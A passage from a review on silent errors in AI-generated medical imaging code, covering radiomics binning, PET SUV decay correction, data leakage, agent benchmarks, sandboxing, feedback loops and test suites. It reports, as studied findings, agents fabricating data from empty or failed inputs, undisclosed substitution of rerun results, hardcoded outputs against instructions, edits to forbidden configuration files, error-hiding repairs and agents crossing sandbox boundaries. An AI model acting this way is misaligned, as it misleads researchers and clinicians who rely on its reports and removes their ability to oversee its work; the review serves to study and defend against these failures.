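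There is no agreement on whether code should group intensities into bins of fixed width or into a fixed number of bins. IBSI advises against a fixed width for raw MRI, whose units are arbitrary, and says that a fixed number of bins may help there. PyRadiomics' *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends a fixed width even for MRI, after normalisation, but notes that no hard evidence favours either method in all cases. A reviewer therefore can't tell whether a width of 25 or a count of 32 is wrong without knowing what the rest of the study used, which is rarely in the same file. When the bin width is fixed, IBSI strongly recommends using the same minimum for all patients, such as −500 HU on CT. A program that uses each lesion's own minimum can give the same tissue different bin numbers in different patients.

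Bin width and number of bins are easy to confuse. On the 3D Slicer forum, lrc_09, a user extracting features from PET scans, had found 64 in the literature and entered it as the bin width. A reply explained that the published 64 was a number of bins. PET uptake values are usually far below 64, so a whole tumour falls in one bin. By the formulas in PyRadiomics' *Radiomic Features*, entropy (a measure of how varied the intensities are) is then 0 and uniformity is 1, whatever the tumour looks like.

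The extraction had finished normally, and lrc_09 asked for help only because so many values were 0 or 1. With the library's default bin width of 25, the error might have been harder to notice. One of IBSI's example tumours has a maximum uptake of 27.8, so at that width the voxels with the highest uptake would fall in a second bin and the features would be ordinary-looking decimals. The post does not mention a language model, but a model trained on the same papers could easily make the same mistake.

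### Uptake values in PET

The standardised uptake value (SUV) compares the tracer concentration in a tissue with the concentration there would be if the tracer had spread evenly through the body:

SUV = concentration × body weight / dose,

with the concentration in becquerels per millilitre (Bq/mL), the weight in grams and the dose in becquerels. For a tumour at 20,000 Bq/mL in a 70 kg patient who received 370 MBq, this gives 20,000 × 70,000 / 370,000,000, or about 3.8.

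That calculation uses the dose at injection. Patients commonly wait about an hour before the scan, and fluorine-18, the usual radioactive label, has a half-life of about 110 minutes. After 60 minutes, about 68% of the activity remains, or 253 MBq. With this dose, the SUV is about 5.5.

The correct value depends on the Decay Correction field in the DICOM header, which records the time to which the scanner has corrected the voxel values. START means the start of the acquisition, ADMIN means the injection, and NONE means no correction. The answer of 5.5 is based on START, where 20,000 Bq/mL is the tumour's activity when the scan began, so the program must reduce the dose to what remained at that time. Under ADMIN, the scanner has already scaled the voxels back to the injection, and the same tumour would be stored as about 29,200 Bq/mL. Dividing by the full 370 MBq dose then gives 5.5, while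 a program that reduces the dose anyway gives 8.1. Code that always reduces the dose, or never does, will therefore be wrong for some files.

A wrong SUV scale looks normal on the screen because every voxel changes by the same factor. The numbers are also plausible, since tumours with an SUV of 3.8 are common. But some lymphoma programs outline the disease by keeping every voxel with an SUV of at least 4, and those would miss this tumour entirely. Normal liver is a useful check because its SUV often averages 2 to 2.5, while the program that failed to decay the dose would report about 1.4 to 1.7. A value that low is possible for one patient but much harder to explain as the average of a hundred patients.

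The error can also create a false change between scans. If a patient is scanned 60 minutes after injection at the first visit and 90 minutes after at the second, a program that does not correct the injected dose for decay will report a 17% fall in SUV for a tumour whose true SUV has not changed.

Whether the SUV scaling error affects the texture features depends on the discretisation. With a fixed number of bins, multiplying every intensity by a constant leaves the bin numbers unchanged, so the texture features are correct even though the SUVs are wrong. With bins 0.25 SUV wide, a tumour that ranges from 0 to 5.5 SUV should occupy about 22 bins but would occupy only about 15. A researcher who checked the pipeline by looking for odd texture values might therefore find or miss the error depending on how the intensities were binned.

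### Leakage between training and test patients

Data leakage happens when information about the test cases reaches a model during development, so its test score overstates how well it will do on new patients. In imaging, splitting the data by slice instead of by patient is an easy way to cause it.

Suppose a dataset has 100 patients with 40 slices each, and the task is to classify tumours as benign or malignant. The common Python function `train_test_split` splits data by row. If each row is a slice and 20% are held back for testing, a typical patient has 32 slices in the training set and 8 in the test set. Neighbouring slices look nearly the same and carry the same diagnosis, so a network can do well by recognising the patient. If a network is right for 70% of new patients, but recognises the patient in 60% of the test slices and repeats the diagnosis it learned, its measured accuracy would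 be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%. These figures are illustrative, and the actual inflation depends on the network and the data.

Splitting the list of patients before collecting each patient's slices fixes the fault. A program can check for the fault by confirming that no patient identifier appears in both sets. This check misses the fault if the code builds identifiers from file names such as `P012_baseline` and `P012_followup`, because it then treats one patient as two.

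Splitting the data by patient doesn't fix the uncertainty estimate. If the test set has 20 patients with 40 slices each and the accuracy is 80%, a formula that treats the 800 slices as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If all of a patient's slices tend to be right or wrong together, the real margin is closer to 18 points.

Leakage can also enter through feature selection. Among 1,000 features of pure noise, about 50 will seem related to the outcome at the usual 5% significance level. If a program selects those 50 using all the patients before splitting the data, the test patients' data influence the selection, and a worthless model will appear to work. Correct code selects the features separately within each training set.

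A coding agent that revises its program to raise a validation score will keep a data leak, because the leak raises the score. The Aachen group held back the test images until its agent had finished, which gives some protection provided that no patient has scans in both the test set and the data the agent used.

### Agents in medical imaging competitions

*ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) tested whether agents could build whole imaging pipelines as well as human competitors. Its 20 challenges came from 10 competitions and covered CT, MRI, ultrasound, X-ray and microscope images. The tasks included segmentation, detection, classification, image enhancement and image quality rating. Each agent received a description, labelled training data, unlabelled test data, a sample submission and a script for scoring its own attempts. It then had 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor, without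 human help.

The researchers ran three agents, AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, on GPT-5 and ranked each against up to ten of the best human entries on the public leaderboard. They converted each rank to a percentile, with 100 for first place and 0 for finishing behind all the human entries in the comparison. Averaged over the 20 challenges, R&D-Agent scored 12.15, AIDE 9.05 and ML-Master 4.53. More than half of the 60 results were 0, though an agent could beat most of a competition's entrants and still score 0 against these top entries. The raw scores are clearer evidence of poor performance. In outlining strokes on MRI, the three agents had Dice scores of 0.04, 0.00 and 0.02, while the human entry scored 0.79.

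Of the 60 runs, 57 produced a result that the researchers could score. In many of those 57, the masks barely overlapped the target, so completion was a very poor guide to whether the pipeline worked.

Giving the agents a good method didn't solve the problem. In a separate test on older competitions, the researchers gave them the winning teams' reports, and several segmentation scores stayed at zero or fell to it. Extra time had mixed effects. On four challenges with 72 hours instead of 24, R&D-Agent's average percentile rose from 25 to 33, while AIDE's fell from about 17 to 6. Kenia and colleagues regard the choice of language model as secondary, but their results make this debatable. On the stroke task, replacing GPT-5 with Claude raised ML-Master's Dice from 0.00 to 0.65, which was still below the human score but turned a useless mask into a rough one. All these models date from 2025, and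 newer ones may do better.

The paper lists flawed preprocessing and invalid evaluation procedures among the behaviours that keep agents from succeeding, but it doesn't count how often they occur. Kenia and colleagues infer from the low scores that agents have trouble with voxel spacing and three-dimensional consistency. That inference is reasonable, but stopping training too early could also produce a low score.

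*ReX-MLE* used GPT-5 to search the agents' logs for 13 practices common among competition winners. One was domain knowledge, such as limiting CT scans to a suitable intensity range or resampling them to equal spacing. R&D-Agent showed evidence of domain knowledge about two-thirds of the time but averaged only the 12th percentile. The search recorded only whether a step was present, so resampling to the wrong spacing would have counted the same as resampling correctly. The paper is therefore good evidence that agents' imaging pipelines often failed, but weak evidence about how often silent errors were the cause.

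### Statistical code for an eye clinic

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) examines individual faults more closely. Wu, Fu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repeat a published analysis from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which covered 7,802 eyes treated for a form of macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. The data were tables of visits, injections and vision scores, with no images. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about code that reads scans, but they are relevant to radiomics pipelines, which end in the same kind of statistics.

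The researchers used three products (Chat, Code and Cowork) and three levels of instruction, and ran each combination three times, for 27 runs. At the first level, the model only proposed research questions. Its 18 questions averaged 4.2 out of 5 for clinical importance and 3.0 for novelty. At the second level, it received the aims, wrote a statistical plan and carried it out. At the third, it received a detailed plan. Of the 18 runs that involved an analysis, 17 produced results.

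For one outcome, the time an eye took to reach good vision, the published analysis included 5,978 eyes. When the model wrote its own plan, all six Chat and Code runs and one of the three Cowork runs included 5,794. Their code used a strict inequality where the original used a non-strict one (as in `>` instead of `>=`), which excluded 184 eyes exactly on the limit.

The main result did not reveal this error, because the median time to good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every run, with or without the missing eyes. Repeating the analysis didn't reveal it either. The six runs agreed perfectly, so a researcher who compared three runs would have become more confident in a wrong number.

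Plan quality did not predict code correctness. The researchers rated two of the nine plans best. The code for one treated vision as categorical, although the plan specified a continuous scale, and the code crashed. The language model then reported results from a corrected rerun without disclosing the substitution. The other plan correctly excluded the number of injections from the statistical model, but its code included it. The least specific plan led to code that selected the correct 5,978 eyes and produced a nearly correct result. Nine plans are too few to establish that plan quality and code correctness are unrelated, but they show that approving a plan does not replace reading the code.

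With a detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs selected the right eyes, but the code included the injection count in the formula even though the plan said to exclude it and explained why. In the original study, each five letters of better starting vision multiplied the rate of reaching good vision by 1.434. This ratio came out between 1.219 and 1.264 in four of the eight runs. In the other four it was close to correct despite the wrong formula, so comparing it with the published ratio would have missed the error in those programs.

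In one run, Cowork wrote Python instead of R and divided the eyes' follow-up into 83,088 time intervals, compared with 35,949 in the original. Concordance, the share of comparable pairs that a model ranks in the right order, rose from 0.749 to 0.867. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, so the error made the model look better. Cowork also reversed the direction of another result, and in its written summary it called the reversal paradoxical and presented it as a finding.

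Some of the discrepancies were differences in units, not errors. Several runs reported a ratio of 1.075 per letter of vision, which is equivalent to about 1.44 per five letters. A reader who compared 1.075 with the published 1.434 would wrongly conclude that the effect had almost disappeared.

Wu and colleagues later found that several variables in the published analysis violated an assumption of its statistical model. They also found that the analysis had not allowed for the similarity between two eyes of one patient, a problem like that of the slices in the leakage example. The runs reproduced these weaknesses, which counted as agreement when their results were compared with the published numbers. None of the original runs tested the assumption, but the model carried out such checks in 17 of 18 runs when the researchers explicitly asked for them.

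The study covers one model and one pre-cleaned dataset, so the error frequencies may not hold elsewhere. The lasting finding is that most errors produced a number within the expected range. The researchers found them by comparing the code line by line with an existing analysis, which a new study would not have.

### Calling fixed tools instead of writing the code

One way to prevent a model from making mistakes in formulas is to have it use existing tools instead of writing the formulas itself. In *mAIstro* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025), a master agent passes a user's typed request to one of eight specialised agents. These have 16 fixed tools, built around established software such as nnU-Net for segmentation and PyRadiomics for features. The model selects a tool and fills in its settings.

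mAIstro completed every task with six of the language models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Smaller models completed between 10% and 55%. Using nnU-Net, the system outlined kidneys on CT with a Dice of 0.95 and kidney tumours with 0.74. These scores come from validation images and from different tasks than those in *ReX-MLE*, so the two studies can't be compared directly. Still, the results suggest that much of the trouble in *ReX-MLE* came from agents building things that already exist.

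A fixed tool removes mistakes in the features' formulas, at least to the extent that its developers have tested them against reference values. It can also report some errors that would otherwise be silent. By default, PyRadiomics stops with an error if the scan and the mask differ in size, spacing, direction or origin. This would catch the mask stored in the opposite left-right direction from its scan, which simple array indexing accepts. The library also rejects a mask that lacks the requested label and a settings file with an unknown setting name or an invalid value.

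A wrong but valid setting passes all these checks. The bin width of 64 that lrc_09 entered is valid, and PyRadiomics correctly computed the features for that width. The organ label can be wrong in the same way. PyRadiomics uses label 1 by default, and in KiTS23, the kidney dataset that Tzanis and Klontzas used, label 1 is the kidney and label 2 is the tumour. If a model wrote code to extract tumour features but kept the default label, the code would return a complete table of kidney features.

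Settings that are reasonable on their own can also cause errors when combined. mAIstro's feature tool offers both normalisation and an adjustable bin width. Suppose a model rescales an MRI scan to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then keeps the default bin width of 25. Nearly all the voxels now lie between −3 and 3. Because PyRadiomics places a bin edge at zero, voxels below the mean fall in one bin and those above it in another. The texture features would then describe a tumour image with only two grey levels, although none of the feature values would need to be 0 or 1.

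Newer tools leave the same choices open. *Reference Manual of MEDiml* (2026) describes a package in which the user sets the number or width of the bins. Salmanpour, Pouria and colleagues (2025) report in *PySERA* that their library reproduces more than 94% of the IBSI reference values, by their own measurement. Its default bin size is 25 for CT, MRI and PET, and the library lists that setting as a whole number, while a PET example in *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (2016) uses a width of 0.2. *PySERA* also has an optional mode that artificially enlarges regions of fewer than 10 voxels so that every feature gets a value. A language model could switch this mode on to remove missing values, and the table would no longer show which lesions were too small to measure.

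Changing tools partway through a study creates errors even when both work as documented. In PyRadiomics, kurtosis, a measure of how peaked the intensities are, is 3 higher than under the IBSI definition. If one hospital used PyRadiomics and another used a program that follows IBSI, a classifier could learn to tell the hospitals apart by this feature.

The tests of mAIstro did not measure any of this. Tzanis and Klontzas counted a task as successful if the right agent completed it without help or critical errors. They also confirmed that samples of the output contained the requested features. These checks show that the system followed the request, but not whether the bin width suited the scans.

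Fixed tools also can't check the data that reach them or the order in which a model calls them. IBSI places the conversion of PET values to SUV outside its scope, so a library can match every IBSI reference value and still receive an SUV of 3.8 that should have been 5.5. In one mAIstro workflow, an agent ranked features by how well they predicted breast cancer response to chemotherapy, and a second agent trained a classifier on the top 20. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on some patients and tests on the rest, gave an accuracy of 67.2%. If the ranking used all the patients, that figure is too high, even though each tool worked correctly.

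A team can reduce these risks by not letting the model choose the settings. *LesionAgent* does this for lesion measurements, which its language model can request but not alter. For radiomics, a person who knows the study could write one settings file for each type of scan and let the model choose only the patients. This is less flexible, since every new type of scan needs a new file. If the model does choose the settings, they should at least appear beside the results. The IBSI manual has a notation for this, in which FBS:0.2 means a fixed bin size of 0.2 and FBN:64 means 64 bins. A reader who saw FBS:64 on a PET feature would have a good chance of catching the mistake in lrc_09.

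## Running generated code in a sandbox and feeding errors back

Running generated imaging code in a sandbox limits the harm it can do to patient data and hospital systems. It also produces evidence about the code in the form of error messages, output files and running times. However, a sandbox can protect every file in a hospital without revealing that a program reports half the true volume of a tumour.

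### Containing the program

The basic control is process isolation. The program runs in a container with its own file system and list of running processes, so it can't open other patients' records or interfere with other software on the machine. *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a sandbox of this kind for general code in eight programming languages. Each language has its own container with limits on memory, running time and the number of processes, and a separate controller restarts the sandbox if it crashes.

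The container should mount the scans as read-only and have a separate folder for results. This protects the scans better than telling the agent not to change them. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of failures in general software, includes an agent that was explicitly told not to modify any existing code but changed core configuration files anyway, causing a boot failure.

Making the scans read-only also prevents a silent error that retries can create. Suppose a script converts stored values to Hounsfield units one slice at a time, with an intercept of −1024, and saves each result over the original. If it crashes after 119 of 196 slices, the next attempt starts from the first slice and converts those 119 again, leaving them 1024 units too low. With read-only files, the script would fail at its first save.

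Blocking network access stops the program from uploading scans, whose headers often contain the patient's name, and from downloading code that nobody has checked. Patient data can still leak through the feedback loop, which sends error messages to the language model. If the model runs on another company's servers, a message about a missing file might reveal the patient's name in a path such as `/scans/Smith_John_1961/`. A team can avoid this by removing identifiers from the files beforehand or by running the model locally.

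Resource limits keep one program from exhausting a shared server, but they can also stop a program whose method is correct. To calculate HD95 for two masks with 50,000 surface points each, a simple script might store the distance between every pair of points. That is 2.5 billion numbers, or 20 GB at the usual 8 bytes each. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures in physics code, where agents often ran out of memory because they stored full matrices instead of compact ones.

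Logs record the commands, library versions and files behind each result, so a team can later find out which code produced which mask, provided the program couldn't edit the log. They don't prevent anything by themselves. AI developers reported in 2026 that their agents had crossed the intended boundaries of test environments, so a hospital should not rely on any single barrier.

### The feedback loop

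Execution feedback works as follows:

1. The model writes a program.
2. The sandbox runs it.
3. If the program crashes, the sandbox captures the error message and the stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to the crash.
4. The model reads both, revises the code and sends it back to be run again.
5. The loop stops when a version finishes without an error or when the number of attempts reaches a limit.

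Feeding errors back can fix a mismatch in the shapes of tensors, the arrays that neural networks use. A U-Net shrinks a scan in stages, then enlarges it again, joining each enlarged version to the earlier one of the same size. If it halves a scan of 196 slices three times, rounding down, it gets 98, 49 and then 24. On the way back, 24 doubles to 48, which doesn't match 49, and the program crashes with a message that it expected size 48 but got 49. Given this message, the language model adds four blank slices to the scan, so that the sizes become 200, 100, 50 and 25, and removes the extra slices from the finished mask. The second run succeeds and the loop stops.

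The error would also have stopped if the model had deleted the last four slices, because the remaining 192 can be halved evenly three times. The program would then ignore 12 mm of the patient's body, along with any lesion there.

A spacing error does not trigger the loop. The program that reports 5.0 mL for the 9.6 mL lesion finishes on its first attempt, so in the log it looks better than the U-Net program, which needed two attempts.

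Even a report of success can be misleading, because command-line programs return an exit code of 0 when they finish normally, whether or not they changed anything. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a model that, while repairing the general machine-learning library scikit-learn, tried to edit a file with a command whose search pattern didn't match the text. The command returned 0 and left the code unchanged. The model then treated its original approach as wrong and switched to a worse one.

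*PRBench* found a large gap between finishing a task and getting it right. It tested whether agents could reproduce the numerical results of 30 physics papers in a sandbox. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for following instructions and delivering the required files, 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data. No agent fully reproduced any paper. In one task, the code ran without an error but left out a reordering step before a Fourier transform, which moved a laser pulse 500 femtoseconds from its true position and out of the output window. Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never worked backwards from an odd result to its cause. The tasks involved no scans, but reordering an array incorrectly is a familiar mistake in imaging code too.

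### NeuroAgent's Generate-Execute-Validate engine

*NeuroAgent* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) extended the loop with a check on the output files. The system, from the University of Southern California, prepares and analyses brain scans. A planning agent works out which scans and steps a request needs. Specialised agents for structural MRI, functional MRI, diffusion MRI and PET write Python scripts that call established programs such as FreeSurfer and FSL.

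The system runs each script in a controlled environment. If the script fails, the agent receives the full stack trace, changes the code and tries again, up to a retry limit. For example, it might correct an import or widen the search range after a failed registration. Once a script finishes, a validator compares the output folder with a predefined layout. It checks that file names follow BIDS, a standard for organising brain imaging data, and that the NIfTI headers have the expected properties. If something is missing, the agent receives a description of the problem and has to rewrite the step.

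Failures that the agent can't repair go to a person through a web-style interface, where researchers can also approve decisions such as the division of tasks. A failure reaches a person only if the system detects it. The system also records completed steps and skips them if an interrupted job restarts. This saves time, since one person's scans take four to eight hours to prepare, but it also leaves a wrong result in a valid file for later steps to use.

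Zhong and colleagues tested the code generation on 33 cases. They checked whether each script had valid syntax, called the right tool, used a real input path, wrote to the right folder and met the constraints of its step, such as file naming. The abstract credits the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B with 84.8% "step correctness", while the conclusion gives 72.7% as the best rate for preprocessing. The detailed results support the abstract. Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.8% both on the step constraints and on all checks together, whereas GPT-oss scored 84.8% on the step constraints but 72.7% on all checks. The percentages correspond to these numbers of cases:

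| Model | Syntax | Tool | Input path | Output path | Step constraints | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 33 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 28 | 28 |
| GPT-oss | 33 | 32 | 33 | 33 | 28 | 24 |
| Qwen3-30B | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 27 | 22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33 | 18 | 31 | 27 | 14 | 0 |

The last column doesn't quite fit the others. Qwen3-30B failed only the step constraints, in 6 of the 33 cases, so it should have passed all the checks in 27 cases instead of 22. Either the overall score includes a check the paper doesn't define, or some of the figures are wrong. The row for Qwen3.5-27B is consistent, so its 84.8% is probably correct, though a sample of 33 is too small for a precise estimate.

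None of these checks tests voxel values. A script could pass all of them and still resample a scan to the wrong spacing. Zhong and colleagues recognise the general problem, writing that "Success in execution does not imply correctness in science", but their validator checks file structure.

A valid file can contain wrong values. Python code often saves a mask with `nib.Nifti1Image(mask, np.eye(4))`. The second argument is the header's position matrix, and `np.eye(4)` sets every voxel to a 1 mm cube. The file opens normally and has a complete header, but a later program that reads the header correctly will report 5.0 mL for the 9.6 mL lesion. Comparing the mask's header with the scan's would expose this mistake, but it would also raise a false alarm if a program had properly resampled the mask to 1 mm cubes, so the validator also needs the step's intended grid as input.

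*NeuroAgent* tested models on eight further cases, in which they wrote code to gather the prepared files into a table with one row per person and date. GPT-oss listed only paths to files that existed and never produced a duplicate row, but only half of its tables matched the reference. A check that files exist will pass even if, for example, a script lists a real scan from the wrong visit.

Using data from 1,470 people, the system distinguished Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition with an AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the automatic preprocessing preserved enough diagnostic information. That seems fair, but the result is limited evidence that the preprocessing was correct, because a classifier can also work well when every PET scan has the same wrong scale, as patients and healthy people still differ.

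In another demonstration, the agent found the expected thinning of the brain's cortex in Alzheimer's disease. It took the thickness values from a summary table by the University of California, San Francisco, so the demonstration appears to test its statistics, not its preparation of scans. The paper doesn't compare the system with a conventional pipeline or report how often the loop fixed a failed script.

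### Repairs that hide an error

The loop stops when the error message disappears, but a model can remove the message without fixing its cause. Some scanners export a whole CT scan as one "enhanced" DICOM file, which stores the pixel spacing in a nested part of the header. The expression `ds.PixelSpacing` works on ordinary files but raises an error on these. A correct repair reads the nested field. A quicker repair, `getattr(ds, "PixelSpacing", [1.0, 1.0])`, assumes 1 mm whenever the field isn't in its usual place. If the true spacing is 0.8 mm and the program still gets the 3 mm slice interval right, a 9.6 mL lesion is measured as 15.0 mL. Only scans from certain machines are affected, so a study that combined several hospitals might find a difference in tumour size that doesn't exist.

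A model can also respond to an error by writing code that catches it and continues. Suppose a program measures tumour volume in 100 patients, where the true average is 20 mL, and it crashes on the 10 largest tumours, which average 100 mL. Wrapping the measurement in `try` and adding `except: continue` stops the crash, but the program then skips those 10 patients and reports an average of 11.1 mL. If the code instead returned an empty mask after each failure, the patients with the largest tumours would appear to have none.

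The measured examples of such behaviour come from outside imaging. In *PRBench*, agents that ran into errors or slow calculations sometimes gave up on the simulation and filled the required tables with fixed values or fitted curves. For one quantum physics task, the plotting scripts drew decay curves from constants written into the code instead of simulation results, although the instructions explicitly forbade this. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the agents drifted away from their instructions over long runs, but they don't count how often it happened.

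Agents can also invent data when the real data is missing. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) gave agents an empty source file in three scenarios, and every model invented data and delivered a report. In one case, the file had nine column headings and no rows, but Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows and described vibration and temperature readings. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes earth science agents that responded to a failed download by filling variables with random numbers, under names that made them look like climate or weather model output.

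*Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a much broader figure from MLR-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, where about 80% of inspected cases had fabricated or invalidated results. Because this figure combines both problems, it isn't a fabrication rate.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found evidence that points to a cause of fabrication other than pressure to finish the task, which is the explanation *SciIntegrity-Bench* offers. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, then made individual tools fail on purpose. Agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3% of 2,100 such runs, ranging from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

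How often agents gave false answers depended heavily on the type of failure. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents gave a false answer in 38.3% of runs. When the system denied permission to read a file, they gave a false answer in 15.3% of runs and admitted failure in 78.1%. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and confidently reported a total of 32,000 instead of 48,750.

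False answers were less common after more retries, at 20.7% after no more than one retry and 7.0% after three or more, which suggests that pressure from repeated failures isn't the main cause. This comparison isn't conclusive, because agents retry most when a file is plainly unavailable, which is also when they are least likely to mistake the response for data. A controlled experiment by Kaynar and colleagues is more convincing. It kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. False answers occurred in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial.

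Agents therefore seem more likely to go wrong when they don't notice a problem than when they are struggling to get past one. Pressure may still explain some of the other failures, particularly in tasks like those of *PRBench* that require a finished file. The finding suggests that imaging agents need particular care with incomplete input. If a transfer delivers only 120 of a scan's 196 slices, the files can load as a shorter but otherwise normal scan, with no error to alert the agent.

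Instructions and monitoring helped less with partial data than with other faults. Telling the agents never to invent a value reduced false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with partial data the rate rose from 38% to 40%. A second model that watched for errors and checked the final numbers against the tools' output reduced the overall rate to 10.8%, but only to 32.1% with partial data. It began watching closely only after an error had appeared, and a total calculated from half a table agrees with the half that the agent received.

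### Restricting the language

Besides using a sandbox to limit what running code can reach, a system can restrict what the code may contain. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the bank Capital One that converts a generated Python program into a tree of its operations and checks them against a permitted list. The system rejects any program that imports a forbidden package or calls a forbidden function, and runs the rest one statement at a time, with time limits, an audit log and a separate process for calls to outside tools. When it blocks a program, another language model explains why, and the original model tries again.

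The developers tested STELP on general code, using 470 short programs with deliberately inserted vulnerabilities and 164 safe ones. It blocked all the unsafe programs and allowed 98.1% of the safe ones, while CodeShield, a Meta tool that searches for known patterns, blocked 68% and allowed 93%. These figures probably overstate STELP's performance, because the developers chose its permissions so that the safe test programs would run. In a separate measurement, also on general code, the model repaired 90.2% of samples in under two retries.

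Shinde and colleagues argue that sandboxes are slow to start when every request needs a new container, and that controlling their network access is complicated. STELP typically added less than a millisecond. But imaging programs need large libraries, and permission to call one function can allow more than it appears to. For example, NumPy's `np.load` can run code hidden in a file if the program turns on one of its options. A container would still limit the damage. STELP and containers work best together, and Shinde and colleagues recommend layers of protection.

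STELP runs code that computes a wrong measurement, just as ordinary Python does. The line `mask.sum() / 1000` only sums voxels and divides, which any useful set of permissions would allow. In a test of 361 programs, STELP gave the same output as standard Python every time. This is the right behaviour for such a system, but it means the lesion volume is still wrongly reported as 5.0 mL.

Rules about what code may contain can catch some of the repairs that hide errors, which a sandbox would run. The earth science system in *From FAIR to AWARE* now stops any program that fills data variables with random numbers, and a tool that can't reach its data must return an error that names what is missing. An imaging team could similarly ban `except: continue` and default values for spacing. Such rules are easy to evade by accident, since `if spacing is None: spacing = (1, 1, 1)` also sets a default but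 is written differently.

A stronger rule would block the error before the code runs. In *LACUNA* (2026), a compiler checks each piece of generated code before it runs and rejects any that needs a capability the surrounding program hasn't provided, such as network access, or that returns the wrong type of result. The model gets the compiler's messages and a limited number of retries. A team could similarly define volume as a type that only one trusted function can create, and have that function require both a mask and its spacing. Code that omitted the spacing would then fail to compile, and the model would get an error message it could use to fix the code. The compiler still couldn't check whether the spacing came from the right scan.

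## Test suites and known-answer checks

A test can catch a wrong result that a sandbox or compiler would miss, provided its expected answer is correct. AutoMedImg, the multi-agent system from Auckland, runs six automatic checks on generated imaging code, and a language model writes most of the tests.

### AutoMedImg's six checks

An agent first examines the dataset and writes a report on it. A verification agent then checks that the report gives the scan type, dimensions, voxel spacing, intensity range and number of cases, and that these entries are consistent. If the spacing is missing, the system repeats the analysis. A wrong spacing is harder to catch because every required entry is still present. For example, for a scan of 512 × 512 × 196 voxels, the report could list the spacing as 3.0 × 0.8 × 0.8 mm, in the reverse order of the dimensions.

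Another agent designs the pipeline, and the verification agent compares the design with the dataset report and a list of imaging conventions. It should reject a 2D network for 3D CT scans, a split that puts one patient in both the training and test sets, or a generic resize like the one in GPT-oss's failed program. This is the check most directly aimed at imaging errors, but it covers only the design. If the design correctly calls for resampling to 1 mm but the code later passes the spacings in the wrong order, this check won't catch the error. In the eye-clinic study by Wu and colleagues, correct plans also led to faulty code.

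The system then translates the design into CSP#, a language for describing processes, and a program called PAT explores the orders in which the steps could happen. PAT looks for deadlocks, where steps wait for each other forever, and for race conditions, where the result depends on which step finishes first. It also tests properties such as

□(test_data_loaded → ◇inference_complete),

where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Whenever the pipeline has loaded the test data, it must at some point finish its predictions. A pipeline that converts intensities to Hounsfield units twice satisfies this property. A team could add a rule that the conversion happens only once, but SimpleITK converts the values as it loads the file, so the design would show a single conversion step and pass. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that imaging pipelines rarely break rules about the order of steps.

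Coding agents now write the modules for data loading, the network, training and inference, and a tester agent runs two standard tools on each module. Pylint checks for faults such as invalid syntax and missing imports. Radon counts the independent paths through the code and estimates how easy it is to maintain. Neither tool would flag `mask.sum() / 1000`, which is shorter and simpler than the correct formula, which also multiplies by the three voxel spacings.

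After these static checks, a language model writes 30 to 40 tests for each module, and the tester agent runs them. Some tests check assumptions about the input, such as whether a batch of scans has five dimensions (batch, channel, depth, height and width). Others check a calculation, such as whether normalised intensities lie in the expected range, and others check that one module's output fits the next module's input. When a test fails, the coding agent receives the details and revises the module. These tests can miss a transposed scan, because a patch of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels has the same shape whatever the order of its axes. They can also use invented inputs instead of real scans. An array of random numbers has no voxel spacing, so code that never reads the spacing may still pass.

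Finally, the system joins the modules and repeats the static checks and tests on the whole pipeline. This catches faults that appear only when real data pass between modules. In one example from the paper, the data module stores each scan under the name `image`, while the network module looks for `data`. Modules that exchange data without errors can still produce wrong results. If the inference module saves a mask on a grid of 1 mm cubes but copies the original header, which gives a spacing of 0.8 × 0.8 × 3.0 mm, later programs can read the file, but any volume they calculate will be 1.92 times too large.

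Pipelines that pass all the checks and score well enough go into a library, and agents can copy parts of them for later projects. Copying saves time, but it could also spread an error that doesn't affect the score, such as the wrong spacing in the saved mask's header.

### Results on six datasets

Zhao and colleagues tested AutoMedImg with five language models on six public datasets. Four require outlining organs or parts of the heart on 3D scans, Promise12 requires outlining the prostate on 2D MRI slices, and OrganMNIST3D requires naming the organ in a small CT volume. The scores are Dice for the first five datasets and accuracy for OrganMNIST3D. The last column gives the best score from five other agent and automated machine-learning frameworks.

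| Dataset | Qwen3-Coder | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Best other framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE22 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| ACDC | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| BTCV | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| FLARE21 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Promise12 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
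| OrganMNIST3D | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

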